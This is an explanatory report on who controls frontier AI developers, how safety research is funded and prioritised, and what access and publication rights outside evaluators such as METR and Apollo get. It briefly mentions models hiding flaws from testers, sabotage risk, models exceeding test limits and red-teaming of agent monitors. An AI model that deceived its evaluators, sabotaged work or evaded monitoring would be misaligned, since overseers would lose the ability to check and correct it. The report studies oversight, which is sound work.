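DeepMind's leaders tried to create an independent check after selling the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board, but never disclosed who sat on it. Over the following years, DeepMind's founders negotiated for more autonomy. They proposed, among other ideas, the kind of legal structure nonprofits use, because they thought a single corporation should not control very powerful AI.

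The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended talks about giving DeepMind more autonomy, and that DeepMind's staff had learned this the month before. Google would continue to oversee DeepMind's work, largely through a council of Google's senior executives. The unpaid panel that reviewed DeepMind's health unit had also failed to win stronger separation from Google's parent company when it asked in 2018, but it had much less influence than DeepMind's founders.

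DeepMind's founders were in a weak position to bargain with Google, which owned the company and paid for its research while it lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year. They could have threatened to resign, but Google would have kept the models, the computers and probably many of the staff. Founders who wait until after a sale to limit the owner's control have to ask the new owner to give up power without getting anything in return. Anthropic's founders wrote their Trust into the company's charter while they still controlled it.

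Alphabet holds the ultimate power over Google DeepMind's leaders, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of its votes. Google had a reasonable argument for keeping control. Otherwise it would have been paying for an expensive laboratory without controlling what the laboratory did, and its shareholders might have objected. An independent board could also have made mistakes that Google had to answer for.

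### Founder control at Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg holds Meta shares that carry ten votes each, which give him a majority of the votes although he owns a much smaller part of the company. He can therefore elect and remove the directors who are supposed to supervise him as chief executive. If Meta's board wanted to stop a release he supported, he could replace the directors.

In October 2026, Meta announced that it would give shareholders a new class of non-voting stock. The Legal 500 described the plan as a way to preserve Zuckerberg's control, and a stockholder quickly challenged it in a Delaware court. The new stock would let Zuckerberg sell or give away much of his wealth without losing votes. The Class F share does something similar for Anthropic's founders, but four of the seven have to agree, and even then they can't appoint most of the board.

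Meta's record on children's safety shows one drawback of such control. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise the subject at its annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times. The shareholders might not have found the right solution, but they had identified an expensive problem and could not make the company act on it.

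Elon Musk's xAI has moved further from outside control. It began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation and gave up that status in 2024. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June, in an offering that concentrated power with Musk. An xAI safety researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release may persuade him to wait, but if he refuses, the researcher has no independent trust or foundation to appeal to.

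## Who decides which safety research gets done?

The people who control an AI company also control its research budget. Safety research includes alignment (work on making a model behave as people intend), tests for dangerous abilities, and defences against misuse. All of it needs staff and computing power that the company could use to build better products.

### How a developer sets its priorities

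Executives divide staff and computing power among the company's teams. Research leads usually choose projects within their team's share. A lead can start a small study without much discussion, but an experiment on a large model may need senior approval because it can require thousands of specialised chips.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic described its compute to investors as "a single, fungible pool". The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run a safety experiment. Anthropic also wrote that demand for compute had historically exceeded its supply, so giving its safety researchers more usually leaves less for other uses.

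Gan built a mathematical model of who should give up compute for safety research. The model starts with a company that puts 50 per cent of its compute into making AI more capable, 5 per cent into safety and 45 per cent into serving customers, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Raising the safety share to about 15 per cent by taking compute from customers lowers that chance to 58 per cent. Using more of the safety compute early lowers it to 51 per cent without taking any more from customers, because early discoveries protect every later model. These figures follow from assumptions about the risk, so they aren't forecasts, and the 5 per cent is not a measurement of any real company. Companies rarely publish how much of their compute goes to safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks,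 which could mean a tenth or a half.

Safety frameworks also affect what researchers work on. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff must test whether new models can help with weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, so somebody has to develop those tests and the matching safeguards. The framework doesn't track persuasion or emotional dependence, so it creates no such demand for research on them. OpenAI can still study them, and said it would research emotional attachment before deciding about erotic chats. But an executive could cancel that research to save money without violating the framework.

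Incidents can change priorities much faster. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run. But incidents are a poor guide to dangers that haven't caused any yet, and a fault that appears only in Swahili may never be reported in the news.

No role that OpenAI or Anthropic has publicly given to outsiders includes a vote on safety research. Anthropic's economic advisers can suggest studies for one project, and the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's directors don't manage the company's research. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI aren't known to give outsiders a vote either.

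### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems much more capable than people. Its new Superalignment team would do the work.

The words "to date" limited the promise to 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's compute later grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2 per cent of the new total. OpenAI could also decide when in the four years to provide it, and no outsider is known to have had a right to check whether it did.

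OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after the pledge. Jan Leike, one of its leaders, wrote on X as he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. More than three years of the pledge remained, so OpenAI could in principle still have kept it, but the researchers with the strongest reason to insist on it no longer worked as a team.

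Others have since proposed minimum shares that would apply to every developer. Gan cites a 2024 paper in which Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI, proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research.

A minimum share of computing power for safety research would be hard to enforce. Cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but telling whether an experiment is for safety or capability is much harder. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. A company could therefore meet a quota partly by relabelling work it already planned to do. An inspector would need to understand the experiments as well as measure the computing power they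 use.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team worked on nearer dangers than the Superalignment team did. OpenAI created the preparedness team in October 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its most advanced models and find ways to reduce them. The team studied persuasion, cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that could copy themselves, according to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026). It also helped write the company's policies on testing and monitoring.

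In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI reportedly divided the team's work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team, stayed at the company to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

The newspaper linked the change to OpenAI's preparations to sell shares to the public. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) also described it as part of a restructuring. Infobae added that Altman had reportedly told employees to put ChatGPT and the company's central goals first.

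OpenAI denied the report. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin added the denial to her article on 18 August and acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

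Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate dangers, and Constantin noted that this arrangement was not in dispute. They differ over whether the people involved are still a team.

Dividing the work lets a specialist in biological weapons work alongside other biologists, which probably improves the research, and it lets Jain compare the results from each group. But Constantin objected that no single team now had a complete view of the work. For example, a model that found software flaws and hid them from its testers might concern both the cybersecurity group and the self-improvement group, and each could leave the problem to the other.

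Outsiders also don't know whether the change reduced the staff or compute assigned to catastrophic risks. Constantin reported that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that three senior people had recently left: Johannes Heidecke, who led safety work; Chloe Bakalar, the ethics chief; and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist. OpenAI would have answered its critics better by publishing staff numbers for each kind of risk, before and after the change, than with a denial.

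### What companies publish

Companies disclose little about their budgets, so researchers have counted the companies' papers instead. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used an AI model to help classify 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, and sorted these into eight categories. For most of the analysis they divided the credit for joint papers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

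The companies' safety papers mainly covered alignment and model testing, usually before release. Universities had a much larger part in research on ethics and bias, including errors that affect people of a particular race, sex or income more than others.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers' titles and abstracts for words about risks to users of AI products. Only 4 per cent of company papers and 6 per cent of university papers matched. The table shows the numbers for five of the topics, after dividing the credit for joint papers.

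| Topic | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 16 | 6 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 |

None of the papers on behaviour covered addiction or users forming relationships with a chatbot. OpenAI's wellbeing advisers later raised those dangers when they objected to erotic chats.

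Strauss and colleagues accused companies of severely neglecting the risks of products in use. Their numbers support a milder criticism, because the universities did only slightly better. The companies published fewer than half as many papers as the universities overall, but nearly as many on false statements and coding errors. Commercial incentives could explain this pattern, since customers quickly notice wrong answers and may stop paying. Strauss and colleagues blamed such incentives too, along with the field's preoccupation with catastrophes that AI might cause in the future.

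No later study seems to have repeated this comparison between companies and universities. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) examined 424 of OpenAI's web articles and 180 of its publications, and found that safety and risk dominated both while ethics remained marginal. *Whose Safety?* (2026) used 69,290 papers from ten major venues to measure how much research from 2020 to 2025 concerned safety, ethics or race, but it compared years and venues rather than companies and universities.

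A count of papers is a poor measure of effort. One paper may take two people a month, while another takes fifty people a year and a great deal of compute. Companies also do research they never publish as papers, so the count is better evidence of what they publish than of what they study. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports in which developers describe their tests of a new model, and didn't collect papers from Meta's website. Their search could also miss a relevant paper that used different words, such as one on "emotional reliance" that never mentioned addiction.

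### Who approves a paper

A company can influence what the public knows about AI safety by withholding its researchers' results. Strauss and colleagues found signs that the companies and universities they studied published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cited a Financial Times report that DeepMind might be withholding research for competitive reasons. They also suggested that DeepMind had become less of a pure research laboratory since it took charge of Gemini, Google's main AI product.

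The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had made its internal review stricter and could hold back generative AI papers for six months if it considered them strategic. DeepMind replied that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. Both could be true, since researchers may be free to publish most papers but have to wait to publish the most important ones.

OpenAI faced a similar complaint about its economic research. The economist Tom Cunningham left the company in September 2025. Wired reported in December that his parting message to colleagues described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for OpenAI. Wired's sources said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy, such as lost jobs. OpenAI replied that its economic research team's rigorous work helped the public understand AI's effects, including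 possible disruption. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing any studies OpenAI withheld.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to review papers. A detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards could help criminals, and a company may not want to give away a discovery that was expensive to make. But a company can also use the same review to suppress a result merely because it is embarrassing. It could reduce suspicion of this by publishing how many safety papers it delayed or rejected each year, with a general reason for each.

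Industry's share of published research has also fallen more widely. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the percentage of papers at five AI conferences with at least one industry author had declined since peaking between 2018 and 2021. Yet *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that other researchers' engagement with industry-funded papers had grown since 2020. Companies can therefore publish a smaller share of the research and still influence what other researchers study.

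### Outside money

AI companies fund some safety research by outsiders. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for academics, nonprofits and students to work on superalignment. Grант recipients don't have to become employees, but the company still decides which problems and researchers to fund. Researchers who hope for another grant may also hesitate to publish harsh findings about the company.

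Governments and charities can choose questions that companies neglect. The UK AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project in July 2025, with £15 million for outside researchers. Its partners included Anthropic and Amazon, so it was not entirely separate from the industry. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million for technical safety research the same year. Three charitable foundations, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, supported the study by Strauss and colleagues, and a developer seems unlikely to have funded that count.

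These funders have little influence over what happens inside the companies. They can finance a study of emotional dependence on chatbots, but they can't make a company share its records of users' conversations. Strauss and colleagues reported that universities' partnerships with companies typically limit access tightly and require the company's approval before publication. Outside evaluators can face similar limits on what they publish. Strauss and colleagues proposed that companies give accredited researchers privacy-protected data on how their products behave in use, with legal protection for both sides.

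Independent funders also have far less money. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. These figures are several years old and cover all AI research, not only safety.

Companies can also hire their critics. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reported in mid-2026 that the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas had left university jobs for the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. Korinek had been an outside adviser on Anthropic's economic council. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earned nearly three times a typical professor's salary, and the move also gave the economists access to information that universities don't have. They may have more influence over research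 as employees than they had as outsiders, but they are less free to criticise their employers in public.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Employees are stakeholders who know what their company is working on and can refuse to work on it. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of several AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, after which AI might improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" that progress. These might include ways to check that a rival company or country had slowed down.

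The letter's signatories did not call for an immediate slowdown, or ask companies to spend more on safety or give staff a vote on research. They addressed the government because each company was under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms themselves.

Many of the signatories already set research priorities, including Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories didn't agree on everything. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good,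 but preferred planning to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter's aim. Altman said in an interview that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only the week before, so the attack may have influenced its support as much as its employees did.

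Anthropic later committed more time and staff to safety. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect the model from theft. Dozens of engineers had already moved from making models more capable to work such as safety, monitoring and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were moving, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued during the delay.

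This is the clearest recent case of a developer shifting staff towards safety, but it's weak evidence that employees can force such a shift, because Amodei had signed the letter himself and had the authority to delay training without it. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that index funds had to buy the stock then.

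Tech Trenches also objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date or could check when training began. But the blog accepted that Anthropic had probably postponed something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It was more sceptical of Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt from the wait, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research.

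## What can outside evaluators see, and what may they publish?

An embedded evaluator could check, for example, whether Anthropic kept its promise to delay training. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, so they could look up when training began instead of relying on an announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit them. Until then, outside specialists had mostly tested models remotely or read documents that a company sent them.

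Anyone can pay to use a released model, but outsiders can test an unreleased one only if its developer lets them. Even METR, the nonprofit that compared developers' safety policies, began with informal pilots. Companies gave it non-public access and computing credits, but no formal arrangement entitled it to either, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

### Three levels of access

Evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information about it and not much time, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They proposed three levels for describing what an evaluator gets:

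- At the first level, evaluators have black-box access, which means they can send the model prompts and read its answers, and they get minimal information about it.
- At the second, they have grey-box access, which reveals some of the model's inner workings, and substantial information.
- At the third, they have white-box access to the model's full inner workings, and comprehensive information.

With the model that helps with break-ins only in Swahili, an evaluator at the first level would find the fault only if they thought to try Swahili. An evaluator at the second level, who has the developer's test plans, might notice that staff had tested only in English. An evaluator at the third level could also study why the refusals fail in Swahili and whether other languages have the same problem.

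The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. Shared access levels would at least ensure that a developer and a regulator mean the same thing when they argue about access. But even full access can't fix a poor test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said it was very hard to make test results informative about other settings, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

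### When evidence of risk is also a trade secret

Information that a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Reuters reported, citing a person who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators, that this overlap leads to arguments and to redactions in reports before publication.

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, a September article said OpenAI's Astra model used a design that improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. Developers read a model's reasoning to catch it misbehaving, so an evaluator would want to warn the public about such a design, but a competitor would want to copy it.

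An evaluator could sometimes satisfy both sides by publishing the consequence and leaving out the mechanism. For example, it could report that OpenAI can read less of Astra's reasoning than of earlier models', without explaining why. But readers would have to trust the evaluator's judgment, and even the consequence might tell a competitor where to look. A company could also call a fact a trade secret because it was embarrassing, and only someone who had seen the omitted passage could object.

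### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had this kind of access when it reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a report on the danger that a model would sabotage Anthropic's work. Anthropic shared unredacted versions of the report and of a draft critique by its internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR also received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees.

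For the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version (METR, 2026). Unlike ordinary readers, it could therefore judge whether those passages weakened Anthropic's argument. It also saw a draft internal review, so it could check whether Anthropic's reviewers had raised problems that the report did not address.

METR still relied on Anthropic to choose the documents and answer honestly. If an engineer had recorded a worrying result and nobody sent it to METR, METR might not have known to ask for it. A company trying to mislead its reviewer could probably have succeeded.

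Omissions are harder to check than redactions. In May 2026, METR reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk that AI would automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) again drew on non-public evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report.

METR's comments may have improved the reports. METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report of 11 February and then a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. It published both reviews, explained how they differed, and said it would publish another if later changes affected its opinion. A company that quietly weakened its report after a favourable review would therefore have risked a public correction.

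METR depended less on Anthropic's account when it could run its own tests. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI and found new weaknesses there.

METR used a different arrangement for a report on the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the text notes it. Every redacted report could include such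 a statement, which is easy to write and reveals no secrets.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Dario Amodei promised evaluators more freedom in September 2026, saying they should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

Reuters reported in October, however, that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately been asking for strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people who knew about the talks said the companies still wanted this on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by 8 October in its talks with some evaluators.

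Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

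OpenAI's denial is narrower than it sounds. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A company with that right can withhold the evidence for a report's most damaging finding without needing to approve the whole report.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced three tiers of evaluator, which Reuters described:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
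- Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
- Evaluators in the third tier have access similar to an employee's, and roughly the same publication rights as the second.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous report, which makes this trial period harder to justify than it would be for an inexperienced evaluator. Anthropic also decides when the trial ends, and until then SecureBio doesn't have the freedom that Amodei promised.

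METR was the only evaluator in the third tier when Anthropic announced the tier. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access roughly equal to that of the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto the METR employees' findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

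Reuters reported that METR could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, while UA.News listed the same subjects as ones Anthropic could redact. The difference matters for architecture. If METR can see a model's design but not publish it, it can still say whether the design is dangerous, but without seeing the design it has to infer the danger from the model's behaviour.

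METR can publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This is a sensible compromise because the removed material stays confidential, but readers learn that METR considers it important. A company that redacts too much would also face public criticism from its own evaluator.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to placing permanent inspectors in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams of inspectors with rotating staff. He argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. METR will have to choose what to examine, and it could easily miss the Swahili fault while investigating something else.

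### Who pays the evaluators?

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was part of a business partner, the consulting firm Accenture. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its models, attack their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Accenture and Anthropic had announced a joint business group in December 2025. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

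The objection is that Accenture could lose business if Faculty publishes something that scares customers away from Claude, even if nobody at Anthropic complains. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that evaluators should be independent of the developer, for example by not owning its shares or receiving its funding. Faculty does receive funding from Anthropic. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical. But when Anthropic announced the deal, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings.

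METR has fewer financial ties to the companies it evaluates. It does not accept payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access and tokens, the units in which they measure use of a model, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Over six months in 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR also says it takes no money from the companies it evaluates or their employees.

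METR's critics focus on its staff and funders. Several of its staff used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and some of its funders have links to effective altruism, a movement that has given heavily to AI safety. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, publicly questioned METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticised the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, after finding the same names recurring across its members. For example, one METR board member had also been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Evaluators who share friends, funders and former employers may overlook the same dangers, though these ties do not show that anybody softened a report. Experience at a developer also helps evaluators find what a developer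 has hidden.

The forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, includes an employment check. Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that this check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator could therefore pass it while negotiating a much better-paid job at the company under review. Stricter rules, such as a waiting period before an evaluator may join the company, could fix that fairly easily.

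Future access is a harder problem. Bak-Coleman argued that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using the prospect of further work to influence a current evaluation. METR and Redwood, which investigated the Hugging Face attack, similarly said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgments in drafting, editing and redacting their report. Neither nonprofit charges for such work, so refusing payment doesn't remove the incentive to stay on good terms with a developer.

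### The Hugging Face investigation and three dismissals

OpenAI first gave METR and Redwood two days at its offices to investigate the attack. They ended up spending six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The researchers also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments.

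The evaluators said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, and they praised the access OpenAI eventually provided. But if they had left after two days, they would have based their report on incomplete transcripts. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's.

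On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

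Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company suspected him of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

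OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. In an earlier statement, OpenAI said the violations included work involving an external organisation that evaluates AI models, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

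The Wall Street Journal's account, as The Free Press Journal summarised it, may explain what OpenAI meant. The company began looking for a leak after the September article about Astra's design. It suspected the three of passing details of its models, partly through disappearing Signal messages, to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company may reasonably dismiss someone who leaks a model's design, and disappearing messages look suspicious in a leak inquiry. But OpenAI employees now have good reason to say as little as possible when an evaluator asks an awkward question. OpenAI could make them less afraid to answer by giving them a written list of what they may share with each evaluator.

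### What OpenAI agreed in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators. The table uses terms that Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quoted or described.

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, with redactions |
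| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning | One run only in the first phase; a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

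Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that OpenAI's monitoring system was down for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find it in the records, Apollo has to leave it out. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from unverified claims from its staff, but it also lets the company withhold true information that only its staff could provide.

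OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to, and those it chooses are unlikely to include the one with the most serious complaint. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluators' teams.

Altman had pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Mowshowitz argued that the November agreements fall well short of that pledge because they are brief pilots without access to the company's internal chat. None of the agreements addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers also considered the terms a retreat from the pledge.

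According to ITPro, OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase, with more embedded evaluations to come later. It plans to give Transluce about eight more weeks in early 2027, along with information on how test results affect release decisions. That information would be a real advance, because outsiders currently can't tell whether the people who approve a release pay attention to the tests.

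### The security case for limits

Developers worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. This is plausible even if everyone involved is honest, because METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies have discussed having their own employees watch evaluators at work, and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Monitoring evaluators would discourage staff from speaking freely. A ban on simultaneous placements is easier to defend but could leave some developers without experienced evaluators.

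Each evaluator that holds a developer's secrets also gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of its own staff.

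Testing can itself be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two outside partners. Some cyber tests use models with lowered safeguards to measure what they can do, so an evaluator with weak controls could cause the kind of incident it was trying to prevent.

These are good reasons to control who handles a model and to remove working attack methods from a report, but not to hide an unflattering conclusion.

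Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) have tried a technical way to protect both sides' secrets. AVERI wanted to test Google's Gemini without showing Google the questions, and Google did not want to hand over the model. Both approved the test code, and special hardware verified that the approved code was running. The encrypted questions and the model then went into a sealed part of Google's computers, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The method gave AVERI access but left the public no better informed about Gemini's safety. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither organization published a safety score for Gemini.

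### The case for stronger rights

More than 100 researchers and evaluators signed an open letter in September setting out five minimum conditions for embedded evaluation, and the number later passed 200. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists them:

- Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control.
- Each developer should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them disclose where they disagree.
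- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, with redactions only for a limited time and for specified reasons.
- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, through lawsuits for example, and evaluators' funding should survive such findings.
- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

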